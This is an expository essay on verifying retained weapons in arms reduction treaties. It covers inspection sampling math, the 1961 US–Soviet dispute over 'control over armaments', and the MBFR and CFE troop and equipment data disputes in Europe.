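# Verifying remaining forces before arms reductions begin

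## What it means to verify the weapons a state keeps

An arms reduction agreement commits rival states to destroy some of their weapons and to hold no more than an agreed number afterwards. Verification is the process of finding out whether they have complied. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations lexicon of arms control (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), divides verification into monitoring, analysis and a final judgement on whether a party has broken its obligations. Governments make that judgement themselves, even where an international agency does the monitoring.

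Suppose a treaty obliges a state to scrap 1,000 missiles, and a foreign inspector watches workers cut up every one. The inspector can report that 1,000 missiles are gone, but cannot tell from watching how many are left. The state has 500 left if it began with 1,500, and 2,000 if it began with 3,000. A rival has to plan against the missiles that remain. These are the state's retained forces, meaning the weapons it keeps after an agreed reduction, lawfully or not. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether destruction should wait until someone could check the retained forces, and the question has come back in later negotiations over very different weapons.

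### Destruction, declared forces and hidden forces

Confirming that weapons have been destroyed is the easiest job an inspector may have. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, a study of how inspectors might verify the reduction of arsenals to zero, Fetter (1996) thinks this is feasible even for nuclear warheads, which no state wants a rival to see inside. Inspectors could be highly confident that a stated number of warheads had been dismantled if they monitored the dismantling plant during the work.

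The forces that a state admits to keeping need a different procedure, which starts with a declaration, the state's formal statement of what it holds and where. For nuclear weapons, Fetter would have the declaration list the location, type, status and serial number of every device, along with the plants that made, stored and repaired them. Inspectors then visit the listed places and compare what they find with the declaration. Once both sides accept the checked figures, they have a baseline, the agreed count of what each holds before reductions start. Without a baseline, neither side can tell how many missiles the other has left after scrapping the 1,000.

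A state's declaration of its weapons is correct if the listed items are what the state says they are, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors with access and suitable instruments can check that a bunker declared to hold 40 warheads does hold 40, and that they are real, since a state might offer up dummies for destruction and keep the real ones. Visits to listed bunkers cannot establish completeness, because any missing weapons would be somewhere else. Hans Blix, when he headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, spoke of an "inherent difficulty in verifying the completeness of an original inventory", referring to South Africa, which had built six bombs.

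States watch one another from outside with national technical means, meaning their own satellites, radars, seismic stations and other remote sensors. The phrase entered American–Soviet treaties in 1972, and Krass (1985) notes in *Verification* that none of the treaties that used it over the following years defined it. The United States did not want to list its more secret sensors, and feared that any it left out would lose the treaty's protection against interference. American negotiators believed that the Soviet Union was unwilling to recognise US listening posts in third countries. Analysts can use national technical means to count silos, submarines and bombers, but not warheads, which crews assemble, move, store and dismantle under cover.

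Verifying those requires on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where limited items are or may be. Tulliu and Schmalberger describe many varieties. Reduction inspections confirm that weapons have been destroyed, and baseline inspections check the opening declaration. A party can demand a challenge inspection at very short notice, and under some agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, these inspections can include undeclared sites.

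A challenge inspection finds hidden weapons only if the party demanding it knows where to look. Fetter adds that a series of fruitless inspections may even help a cheating state, which can cite them as proof of innocence or plant false leads to draw inspectors to the wrong place. Searches made without a list of weapons have a poor record. Melman (1958) reports in *Inspection for Disarmament* that the British authorities in Palestine searched roads, ports and houses under curfew but found no more than 1% of the arms that the Jewish underground made or smuggled in. In Weimar Germany, the organisers of secret rearmament kept "floating inventories" of packaged weapons, which they moved continually around the freight system so that no warehouse held them.

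The Palestine figure should be treated with caution. Melman drew on people who had run the operation and may have exaggerated its success. Hiding the weapons was also easier because most were small and a sympathetic population shielded the people who hid them. But nuclear warheads are also small enough that several would fit in an ordinary garage.

### Why a small hidden stock comes to matter

Suppose a state hides 200 warheads. If its legal force is 5,000, they add 4%, which would hardly alter a rival's plans. If its legal force is 500, they add 40%. If the treaty limit falls to 100, they add 200%, and the state has three times as many warheads as a rival that complies.

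Actual uncertainty about arsenals has been far larger than 200. In 1992 the CIA put Russia's stockpile at 30,000 warheads, plus or minus 5,000, and Fetter notes that later statements by Russia's atomic energy minister cast doubt even on that range. The margin of error equals the largest force in the example above. It gave little cause for worry in 1992, because both sides had warheads to spare, but it would make a limit of 500 worthless.

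Accounting for the explosive material is difficult too. Fetter reports that the United States had produced or acquired 111.4 tons of plutonium, and that its records were off by 2.8 tons. He attributes most or all of the discrepancy to measurement and record-keeping errors, and knows of no evidence of loss or theft. Still, 2.8 tons would be enough for 700 weapons at the 4 kilograms per weapon he assumes elsewhere, and a foreign inspector would have only American assurances that it had not been used to make them.

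A rival fears that such gaps could allow breakout, a rapid return to forbidden force levels from hidden stocks or new production. New production is much easier to detect than hidden stocks. Melman estimated that building 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate a major country, would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years. A cheating state would have to conceal many stages of that work at once, while inspectors would need to detect only a few. Fetter estimates that a secret programme to make nuclear material and bombs would involve several hundred scientists and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. By contrast, maintaining a few dozen old warheads takes only a small trained crew and, depending on the design, some new parts every 20 or 30 years.

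Existing stocks are also quicker to use. Hidden warheads are ready or nearly ready. A former nuclear power with separated plutonium might need a month to make a bomb, by Fetter's estimate, while an industrialised country that first had to build a reactor and processing plant would need one to two years. A rival's existing stocks, which inspectors are least likely to find, therefore also give the least warning.

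Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, generalized this kind of reasoning in 1961 into a rule that the fewer weapons the parties keep, the less error they can tolerate and the more inspection they need. Krass thought the rule misleading. Arsenals grew for two decades after Wiesner proposed it, which should have relaxed the demand for inspection, but the demand became stricter. Krass blamed Wiesner's assumption that distrust stays constant while the weapons disappear. He thought the record better fitted the idea that suspicion rises and falls with the armaments.

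That is a good objection to the rule as a forecast of what governments will ask for, but a weaker one to the arithmetic. Two hundred hidden warheads are twice a legal force of 100, and friendlier relations change only how much the parties mind. Fetter accepts both points. He concludes that no inspection system could rule out a dozen or even a hundred hidden bombs, so states will disarm completely only when cheating on that scale seems to them unlikely or unimportant.

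### What random visits can catch

Inspectors seldom have the time or the permission to visit every declared site, so they sample. Let a state declare N sites, of which k are in violation, and let inspectors choose n at random. C(N, n) stands for the number of different ways to choose n sites from N. Of those choices, C(N−k, n) miss every violating site. The chance of visiting at least one violating site is therefore:

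1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

If 5 of 100 declared sites are in violation and inspectors visit 20 at random, the chance of missing all five is (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 32%. The inspectors therefore have a 68% chance of reaching at least one, and they would have to visit 45 sites to raise that to 95%. If the state keeps everything illegal at one site, 20 visits have only a 20% chance of finding it.

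Sampling works on individual weapons as well as on sites. In an example from Fetter, closely examining 28 warheads drawn at random from a stock of about 1,000 gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of the stock is genuine. If only 1% are fakes, the same sample has about a one-in-four chance of including one. The required sample size depends mostly on the fraction of fakes and hardly at all on the size of the stock, so a modest number of inspections can expose large-scale cheating but will usually miss small-scale cheating.

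The formula covers only declared sites, so inspectors could visit all 100 without any chance of finding a warehouse that the state never listed. It also assumes that an inspector recognises a violation on arrival, which is a strong assumption when the violation may be a dummy warhead in a closed container. Fetter suggests giving every declared warhead a unique tag. An untagged warhead found anywhere would then be evidence of a violation, and inspectors would not have to count the whole stock to detect one.

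Inspections that find no violations may not settle whether a state is complying. Krass discusses a similar case, in which one side opens a random selection of shelters to show how many contain mobile missiles, and argues that the same observations can support both a presumption of compliance and a presumption of cheating. The numbers above support his argument. Suppose a government is 90% sure that five of the 100 sites are in violation, and thinks the only alternative is full compliance. After 20 clean visits it should, by Bayes' rule, still be 74% sure, and it will still refuse to cut its weapons. A government that began at 10% should, on the same evidence, come down to about 3%.

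More visits would make inspectors less likely to miss every violation. A second independent draw of 20 sites reduces the chance of missing all five to about 10%, if the illegal items stay where they are. Fetter warns against drawing the same reassurance about undeclared stocks. If those weapons are well hidden, inspectors are hardly more likely to find them in the tenth year than in the first, even though ten years without a discovery may reassure people.

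### The order of cutting and checking

Melman regarded the order of steps in disarmament as a political problem that technical studies could inform but not settle. Four orders are possible. Under verification first, the parties declare their forces and inspectors check what each side will keep before anyone destroys weapons. Under the opposing position, cuts first, the parties destroy weapons at once and check the remainder later. They may also make cuts without ever checking the remainder, as under the 1991 pledges by Washington and Moscow on short-range nuclear weapons. Finally, the parties can alternate, making a limited cut, checking, and then cutting deeper if the checks go well.

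Fetter expects verification and reductions to roughly alternate, because he thinks each verified reduction builds the confidence needed for the next. He is wary of delaying the checks, because if a state melts down or reuses the nuclear parts of its old warheads unobserved, inspectors cannot later establish independently how many warheads there were. He also prefers early declarations, made while a state still has thousands of weapons and little to gain by lying about a few. States have resisted such openness, mainly because they fear exposing warhead designs or the condition of their forces.

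The main reason to wait for verification is that cutting from an unchecked total can make a rival's hidden force, which hardly mattered before, a serious concern for an honest state. The main reason not to wait is that it may never be possible to prove a declaration complete, and if a state insists on proof, both it and its rival keep all the weapons they were prepared to give up.

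## The 1961 dispute between Washington and Moscow over inspecting retained forces

The dispute between Washington and Moscow over whether verification should precede cuts began in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. The United States would hand over its own activities in stages, and would give up no bombs until a system of control was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed, for the Soviet Union, that states first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and then work out how to enforce the ban. The parties would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and would have another six months to pass laws punishing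 violations (Finkelstein 1962, *Arms inspection*).

Each plan favoured its sponsor. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while international officials took charge of Soviet atomic plants. The United States would have had to destroy those bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Krass's SIPRI book, still finds little reason to doubt that both governments believed what they said, and attributes their differences to their histories and societies.

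In later talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the negotiators to hunters who quarrel over which mothballs to buy for a bearskin while the bear is still alive. An American could reply that there is no point in shooting the bear if nothing will preserve the skin. SIPRI accepts that reply but sees a practical advantage in the Soviet approach, because hunters who already own a skin have a shared reason to find the best preservative available, while those who insist on a perfect one beforehand may never hunt. But both hunters would lose equally if the skin spoiled, so the comparison omits Washington's worry that failed inspection could leave an honest state disarmed and its rival armed.

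On 10 May 1955, Moscow acknowledged that a state could make atomic weapons in secret, beyond the reach of international control, which weakened the case for an uninspected ban. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) says that this effectively ended Soviet demands for a simple prohibition. But the same Soviet statement warned that an agreement to inspect would create "a false sense of security". By then the dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first had narrowed. The Western powers wanted inspectors in position before each stage of disarmament began, while Moscow wanted them to take up their posts as it began. The two sides were further apart on access. The West would let inspectors enter any installation their duties required, while Moscow would admit them only to objects that the parties had specified as subject to control.

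### The sentence that Moscow would not accept

In 1961 the two governments tried to agree on principles for a wider negotiation on general and complete disarmament, under which states would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and a United Nations peace force. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, represented the United States, and Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister, represented the Soviet Union. McCloy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he had worked on the American position of 1946 as a member of the "Baruch Committee" (*Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, Wilson Center, 1961). McCloy and Zorin met in Washington in June, in Moscow in July and in New York in September.

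Both sides used the word "control" for inspection and every other kind of verification. The first American draft, in the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, called for effective verification of all disarmament obligations "through the entire process". According to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, Zorin said at the end of June that the Soviet Union would accept any controls Washington wanted if Washington accepted the Soviet programme for complete disarmament, but he feared that the Americans really wanted isolated measures involving "control over armaments". Soviet diplomats favoured "control over disarmament", in which inspectors watch a state destroy the weapons it has agreed to destroy. Under control over armaments, inspectors also examine the forces the state retains.

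Khrushchev raised the objection with McCloy in person on 27 July, during a crisis over Berlin and after complaining at length about Kennedy's plans to enlarge American forces. In the Soviet record of the meeting, the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he said that monitoring before disarmament "would be nothing other than intelligence". He said that once the Americans had seen what the Soviet Union possessed, they might decide that they were weaker than they had thought and abandon disarmament. He wanted each stage of cuts to have its own monitoring, covering only those cuts. After complete disarmament, inspectors could go anywhere, because there would be nothing left to spy on. Until then, he would accept them at railway junctions, ports and airfields, but would keep them away from Soviet missiles for as long as the United States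 had bases abroad.

He conceded that bombs were easy to hide, and proposed first eliminating the missiles, aircraft, submarines and bases needed to deliver them. After that, he argued, there would be no sense in keeping the bombs. But someone would still have to check that a state that had destroyed all its declared missiles had not hidden others.

On 14 September McCloy presented a new draft. At the same session, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961), Zorin said that control that went beyond disarmament measures became intelligence collection. McCloy admitted that inspection could cause problems for both countries, but saw no justifiable reason for the United States not to demand authentic verification. By 18 September Zorin had accepted the whole American draft except for one sentence in paragraph 6. That sentence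 required verification to show both that agreed reductions had taken place and that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage".

McCloy and another American negotiator, Arthur Dean, advised Washington that day to give up the sentence. In their *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department of State*, they argued that refusing would look like searching for a pretext, since Moscow had accepted everything else and agreed to leave the disputed point for later negotiation. The United States had said it would start substantive talks without any agreed principles, so it could hardly make one sentence a condition. They also wanted to break what they called the Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament. To protect the American position, they would file a memorandum on it at the United Nations, restate it in a letter to Zorin, include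 it in the American disarmament plan and repeat it in public. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the White House the next day that he could live with the arrangement, provided officials made clear to the press that it was not a disarmament agreement.

The two governments sent the agreed text to the United Nations on 20 September as the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961), under the names of Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador there. Even without the sentence, paragraph 6 requires strict international control "from beginning to end" and gives inspectors access without veto to all places, as necessary for effective verification. It also makes the extent of control depend on what is needed to verify the measures of each stage. Zorin could read this as limiting inspectors to the weapons a state was destroying, while McCloy could read it as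 covering retained forces, because verifying a limit requires counting the forces a state keeps.

Paragraph 4 gave the Americans a firmer requirement. Before moving to a new stage, the parties must decide that they have carried out and verified the previous stage's measures, and that any extra verification arrangements for the next stage are, "when appropriate, ready to operate". McCloy's June draft had required only that the parties agree on those arrangements.

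Each side then restated its view in a letter dated 20 September. McCloy, as quoted by SIPRI, repeated the deleted words about retained forces as the American interpretation of the principles. Zorin replied that the Soviet Union favoured the strictest international control over disarmament measures but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". The telegram shows that McCloy had planned his letter as part of the compromise, although in SIPRI's account he seems to add a condition immediately after the agreement. It also shows that both governments knew they were publishing principles with this disagreement unresolved.

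### A count of what remains, or a list of targets

Dean defended the American position in 1962 at the eighteen-nation committee's negotiations in Geneva, saying that the type of control needed depends on the nature of the obligation. Finkelstein explains that if a state promises only to scrap 100 tanks, an inspector just needs to see the wreckage. If it promises to cut its tanks by a percentage, someone must also verify the total it started from. A promise to stay under a ceiling requires a count of what is left, and a promise to stop producing something requires a search for secret production elsewhere. Finkelstein found it hard to see how anyone could reasonably disagree with this reasoning.

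Suppose two rival states each have 1,000 missiles. One declares them all, while the other declares 800 and hides 200. Under a treaty that limits each side to 700, the dishonest state destroys 100 in front of inspectors and keeps 900, which is 200 more than its rival. Under a treaty that cuts each side by 30%, it destroys 240 and keeps 760, which is 60 more than its rival. Under either treaty, inspectors confined to the destruction site would report full compliance.

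The American plan of April 1962 would cut nuclear delivery vehicles and other major weapons by 30% in its first stage, in three annual steps of 10%. Finkelstein calculates that if one side failed to make its cuts in any one year, the other would risk a disadvantage of less than 10%, and would still have 70% of its original forces at the end of the stage. He considered that risk tolerable. However, his calculation leaves out any weapons that a rival never declared.

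The Soviet Union objected that inspection would reveal targets for an attack. To confirm that a state has no more than 700 missiles, inspectors have to visit launching sites, and their report would show where those sites are. SIPRI shows that this concern had a real basis. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed Open Skies, under which each country would photograph the other from the air and hand over blueprints of its military establishments. The United States already had the weapons for a nuclear attack on Soviet forces but lacked accurate information on where to aim them. Open Skies might have reduced the fear of surprise attack, but it might also have supplied that information.

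Finkelstein accepts that Soviet forces depended on secrecy far more than Western ones did. A state with a few missiles that it cannot move or protect may lose its ability to retaliate once an enemy knows where they are. Early inspection could therefore make such a state less safe even if both sides had declared everything honestly. The harm would come before the cuts meant to compensate for it, and if the other side then abandoned the treaty, it would keep the information.

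At Geneva, Rusk tried to answer the charge of espionage by pointing out that on-site inspections under the Western proposal for a test ban would cover at most one part in 2,000 of Soviet territory in a year. Finkelstein found the speech convincing, but Rusk was talking about visits to the sites of suspicious tremors, and Finkelstein concedes that a limit on strategic missiles would involve inspecting launching sites. Finkelstein also gives a better reply, which is that the secrecy was becoming less valuable anyway because American aircraft had already photographed a good deal and satellites were probably starting to do the same.

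### Opening the country zone by zone

The Americans tried to meet the Soviet objection by proposing to open each country to inspection gradually. Their plan of April 1962 included a form of zonal inspection, an idea that Finkelstein credits to Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor. A state would divide its territory into an agreed number of zones and declare how many weapons and troops it had in each, without giving their positions. The other side would then choose some of the zones. The state would disclose exact locations only in those zones, and inspectors would check the declared items there and look for undeclared ones. Other arrangements would stop the state from secretly moving weapons between zones. More zones would open as disarmament went on, until inspectors could enter the whole country.

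Suppose a country has ten zones and opens three after cutting 30% of its arms, with a random draw deciding which three. An illegal stock kept in one zone has a 30% chance of being in an open one. If the state spreads the stock over three zones, the sampling formula gives the chance that at least one of them opens:

1 − C(7, 3) / C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120 ≈ 71%

If the country later opens six zones, after cutting its arms by 60%, the chance of detecting a hidden stock rises to 60% if it is in one zone and about 97% if it is spread over three. A cheating state would do better to keep everything in one place, although a single successful search would then uncover all of it.

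These figures assume that inspectors always find an illegal stock if they search the right zone, but British experience in Palestine suggests that they would not. If a search succeeds only half the time, inspectors with three open zones have a 15% chance of finding a stock kept in one zone and about a 40% chance of finding part of a stock spread over three. If the state can move the weapons to a closed zone after the draw, inspectors have almost no chance of finding them.

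The American proposal did not specify that zones be chosen at random. Finkelstein expected governments with good intelligence services to influence the choice to suit themselves. This would help an inspecting government follow up a suspicion, but it would also let that government choose the zones with the most missiles, since the other state would already have declared how many each one contained.

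Finkelstein thought the scheme was a promising way to limit how much early inspection revealed. For Moscow, however, it only reduced the problem, because inspectors would still map the retained forces in every zone they entered. Six days after the Americans presented their plan, Zorin called such control over armaments a "legalized system of international espionage".

### Wiesner's curve and the Soviet missile offer

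The American plan also tied the extent of inspection to the amount of disarmament and to the risk that a violation would pose. This is the idea behind Wiesner's curve, a graph of how much inspection is needed at each level of disarmament. The curve rises because, under Wiesner's rule, deeper cuts need closer inspection.

The ten zones show why. Suppose each side begins with 1,000 missiles, a hidden force becomes dangerous once it reaches 10% of the legal one, and a cheating state hides its missiles in batches of 25, with one batch to a zone. After a 25% cut, the legal force is 750, so a dangerous hidden force is 75 missiles spread over three zones. Inspectors who open three zones have a 71% chance of finding some of them. After a 75% cut, the legal force is 250, so a single batch of 25 is dangerous, and inspectors must open seven zones for a 70% chance of finding it.

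The result depends on how the state hides its missiles. If it can put all 75 in one zone, inspectors need to open seven zones after the first cut as well, and the curve no longer supports starting with light inspection.

Increasing inspection gradually partly met Khrushchev's demand that each stage have its own monitoring. But percentage cuts need a reliable starting total, so the American plan required a baseline at the start, when the gradual schedule allowed the least inspection. Finkelstein describes two responses. Some people wanted to begin cutting with light checks, hoping that experience would make stricter ones easier to accept or unnecessary. Others argued that states would eventually need rigorous inspection and should show their commitment by accepting it from the start.

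Wiesner wanted inspectors to gather only long-term strategic information, such as the location, number and quality of weapons. He wanted to avoid systems that depended on rapid reports and quick reactions, because they would have to be extremely reliable. His approach would have spared the Soviet Union continuous surveillance of its forces, but it would still have revealed the location of its missiles, which Khrushchev had refused to disclose.

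Moscow made a concession of its own in September 1962. Its plan had called for destroying all means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage of disarmament, but Gromyko now proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep a strictly limited number of intercontinental missiles on their own territory until the end of the second stage, along with some anti-missile and anti-aircraft missiles.

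Hidden missiles would have been less dangerous if both sides had kept small forces. A state with 20 hidden missiles could threaten a rival that had none, but a rival that had kept 100 and could protect them from attack could still retaliate.

The offer was hard to reconcile with the Soviet refusal to accept control over armaments. Inspectors could verify the new limit only by examining the forces each side now relied on for its survival. The smaller those forces were, the more useful it would be for an attacker to know each location. Even with the offer, the two plans still differed greatly on the size of the first cut, since the Americans proposed to keep 70% of their delivery vehicles through the first stage.

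### Why none of the proposals became a treaty

Inspection was only part of the disagreement. The United States wanted to cut all major weapons by the same percentage, which would have preserved its nuclear lead at lower numbers. The Soviet plan would have removed most of that lead, along with the American bases abroad, in the first stage. Finkelstein says the two governments had done very little real bargaining since the war because they thought their positions were too far apart and felt no great pressure to compromise. He suspects they sometimes chose to argue about inspection because bargaining over weapons would have revealed what they most wanted to keep.

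The American papers from 1961 partly support this suspicion. Before the September talks, the State Department told its negotiators that the Soviet Union was in a "highly vulnerable propaganda position", and McCloy and Dean spent much of their telegram on how a refusal would look. SIPRI reports that both governments made proposals they expected the other to reject, and doubts that the United States would have welcomed the inspection it demanded. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, thought the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed would not like to see "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works".

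Even sincere negotiators would have had to deal with Soviet secrecy, which protected missiles and which Finkelstein also considered essential to the Communist system of government. He cites the British scholar Hedley Bull, who thought inspectors could hardly do their work in the Soviet Union without undermining the character of its society. Rusk told the Geneva conference that "secrecy and disarmament are fundamentally incompatible". If they were right, Washington was asking Moscow to change its form of government in return for a disarmament treaty.

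Finkelstein did not expect governments to agree soon on inspection thorough enough to give them full confidence. He thought progress might depend on their accepting a coarser system, designed to catch only violations large enough to upset the military balance. Such a system could have allowed some cuts to begin without a complete inventory of either side's forces, provided both sides kept enough weapons to make smaller violations harmless.

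## Conventional forces in Europe: agreeing on the starting numbers before cutting

In October 1973, diplomats from twelve NATO countries and seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, met in Vienna to negotiate cuts in the armies facing each other in Central Europe. These talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) ended without an agreement in 1989. A second negotiation over much the same armies opened in Vienna in March 1989. It produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990, under which the parties took more than 50,000 weapons out of service over the next five years. In both negotiations, the governments had to decide how far they needed to agree on each side's starting numbers before making cuts.

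### Two counts of the same army

NATO wanted each alliance to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops in an area covering the two Germanies, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Low Countries. The negotiators needed a starting total to work out how many soldiers each side would have to withdraw. In November 1973, NATO presented estimates of 925,000 Warsaw Pact ground troops and 777,000 of its own. The Warsaw Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops.

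That December NATO presented updated figures, which put the Pact's ground forces more than 150,000 higher than the Pact's own count. To reach the ceiling, the Pact would have to withdraw more than 260,000 soldiers by NATO's count, but 105,000 by its own (Brady 1981, *Negotiating European Security*).

Suppose the Pact had roughly 960,000 soldiers, as the West estimated, but made cuts based on its own figures. It would have withdrawn 105,000 soldiers in front of observers and announced that it had reached 700,000, while still having about 855,000. NATO would actually have gone from 791,000 to 700,000. The treaty was meant to produce equality, but the Pact would have had 21% more troops than NATO before it and 22% more afterwards.

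The Warsaw Pact replied that the two sides were already equal, so both could cut by the same percentage, about 17%, without agreeing on any totals. This would work only if the two sides were in fact equal. By Western figures, 17% cuts would have left about 797,000 Pact troops facing 657,000 from NATO. In 1978 the Pact accepted the common ceiling of 700,000, but only if the West accepted its data.

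Brady suggests that the gap may have come from different counting rules, so neither side was necessarily lying. NATO counted everyone in army uniform as a member of the ground forces, while the Pact counted people who did jobs that normally belonged to ground forces. Someone in army uniform who did another kind of work would appear in NATO's total but not in the Pact's.

Western negotiators asked for figures division by division, which would have revealed where the two counts differed. A partial breakdown in 1978 had already shown that most of the gap was in Soviet and Polish forces. The Pact refused to break the figures down further, arguing that the West was using the dispute to find out how Eastern armies were organised. It also pointed out that the West could not promise that more detail would settle the matter. The Pact was repeating Zorin's objection of 1961, this time to tables of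 figures, before any inspector had asked to enter a barracks. When the two sides updated their data in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000. By January 1986 the Christian Science Monitor, in *Soviets and US*, put it at about 180,000.

### How good NATO's own figures were

Western governments judged the Eastern declaration against their own estimate, but they kept having to correct that estimate. In December 1973 the CIA (1973) changed its figures for Warsaw Pact air forces after it began to account for staff in rear services. Five months later, in a joint memorandum with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the CIA (1974) raised its estimate of Soviet tanks in the area by about 500. Its analysts had assumed only some Soviet divisions had received extra tanks, but now believed nearly all had.

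As the tank correction shows, analysts made such estimates by identifying the divisions and multiplying by the equipment or men they thought each one had. A small error in the figure per division therefore adds up across a large army. An analyst who credits each of 50 divisions with 500 men too many will overstate the total by 25,000.

In August 1983 an American interagency group wrote that intelligence had "no direct means of counting men". Hill (1983), a State Department official, forwarded the group's secret paper, *MBFR Options*, to the White House. The group had high confidence that analysts would promptly notice changes in force structure large enough to threaten NATO, but low confidence that they would promptly notice a violation of up to several tens of thousands of men. It also had low confidence for the non-combat elements that made up about a quarter of Pact ground forces, and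 expected its confidence to remain low even with every inspection measure NATO was asking for.

A quarter of 960,000 is 240,000, so the part of the Pact's army that Western analysts could estimate least well was bigger than the gap they were arguing about. NATO was therefore asking the Pact to accept a number that NATO could not have proved, though this does not mean the Eastern figures were right.

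NATO wanted the two sides to agree on the data before they signed a treaty, but only a treaty would give inspectors the right to enter Eastern barracks and count. Until then, each side could only repeat its own figures. The interagency group recognised this problem and compared three options for when the two sides should agree on the data.

The first option was to keep insisting on agreed figures before signing a treaty. The group thought this position coherent but expected it to prolong the stalemate. Under the second option, the parties would sign a treaty, inspect each other's forces, and make cuts only if the inspections led to agreed figures. Inspectors would visit a random sample of Eastern units, which would provide useful evidence but not proof. No soldier would leave until the numbers were settled, so NATO would risk little. But the group thought that allies and the public would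 see the change as cosmetic, and that Moscow would dismiss it as a more intrusive way for the West to prove its own data.

The third option was to withdraw 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops first and agree on the data afterwards. West Germany and Britain favoured versions of this. American officials worried that if the later inspections failed to produce agreement, the United States would find it politically impossible to send its soldiers back. They also feared that allies short of recruits or money would press for more cuts on the same terms, arguing that the method was working.

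### The offer of 1985

On 5 December 1985 President Reagan said that NATO would no longer insist on agreeing Eastern troop levels before an agreement was signed (Reagan Library, 1985). The United States would withdraw 5,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 11,500, and both alliances would then promise not to increase their forces in the area for three years. The British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told Parliament the same day that prior agreement on data had for many years been "the principal stumbling block" (Hansard, 1985).

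Each superpower would have withdrawn only 2% to 3% of its ground troops in the area, measured against NATO's 1973 estimates, so neither could have lost much if the other had lied. But NATO wanted extensive inspection in return. The two sides would exchange data on their remaining forces down to battalion level, including the location of every barracks, and each could make 30 inspections a year that the other could not refuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West Proposes Military Pullback for Central Europe*.

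NATO had therefore changed the order of the steps without giving up the inspection of retained forces. In his statement, Reagan explicitly called for measures to verify the troops who stayed as well as those who left. Verification of the remaining troops was what mattered to the Soviet Union. In another statement, in May 1986, the White House complained that the East had rejected the Western terms and gone back to verification proposals two or three years old (Reagan Library, 1986). This was one side's account of the other, but the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Mikhailov, largely supported it in January 1987 when he called the Western offer meaningless and asked for a "simple agreement" to cut troops without verification measures (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

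Neither alliance had entered the talks mainly to reduce its army. Brady writes that the Soviet Union agreed to them in exchange for a European security conference, while the Nixon administration used them to hold off senators who were demanding that American troops come home. The administration could argue that it made no sense to withdraw soldiers for nothing when it might trade them for Soviet ones. The 1983 paper shows that officials were still thinking this way. They worried that a stalemate would encourage Congress to cut troops and that a partial agreement would encourage allies to cut defence budgets, so the most convenient result was a negotiation that kept making progress without concluding. Bluth, working from newly opened archives, writes that the Warsaw Pact wanted to preserve its advantages while restricting the West German army.

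The dispute over data mattered because the Pact could have kept about 150,000 extra soldiers under a treaty based on its own figures. But the talks failed even after NATO set the dispute aside, which suggests that it was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one.

### Counting tanks instead of soldiers

In June 1986 the Warsaw Pact proposed that the two alliances remove more than a million troops across Europe, starting with 100,000 to 150,000 on each side. Western analysts quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *West unsure of what to make of pact offer* thought the Pact aimed to end the Vienna talks by greatly widening their scope.

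The joint statement from the 1988 Moscow summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, welcomed progress towards a mandate for new talks on conventional forces but left the sequence of the negotiation open. Some accounts go further and say the two leaders agreed there to exchange data, verify it and then reduce forces, in that order.

Both alliances published force data before the talks began. In November 1988 NATO published a count of both sides' forces and arranged to hand it to the Warsaw Pact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. The Pact published its figures on 30 January 1989 and still claimed rough parity. Its numbers differed from NATO's, especially on NATO's own strength, but an American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* thought them "in the right ballpark".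 Moscow had meanwhile announced that it would cut its army by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty.

The new treaty limited five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains: tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Late in the negotiations, the parties dropped limits on troops, which removed much of the problem that had defeated the earlier talks. Inspectors can count tanks directly, while counting troops requires agreement on who belongs to the ground forces. The treaty gave each alliance the same ceilings and also capped what any one country could hold, at 13,300 in the case of tanks.

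The 22 signatories exchanged data on their forces when they signed the treaty. Almost at once, the Soviet Union maintained that about 3,500 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns belonging to its naval infantry and coastal defence forces did not count towards the limits. None of the other signatories accepted this reading. The American government refused to send the treaty to the Senate until June 1991, when Moscow made a legally binding promise to bring the equipment under the limits. Ronald Lehman, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators that the data exchanged at signature had alerted the United States to the problem, according to a transcript of a 1991 hearing published by the Federation of American Scientists. Because the parties declared their forces at signature, they could argue about the declarations before they had scrapped any equipment.

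### Four periods of inspection

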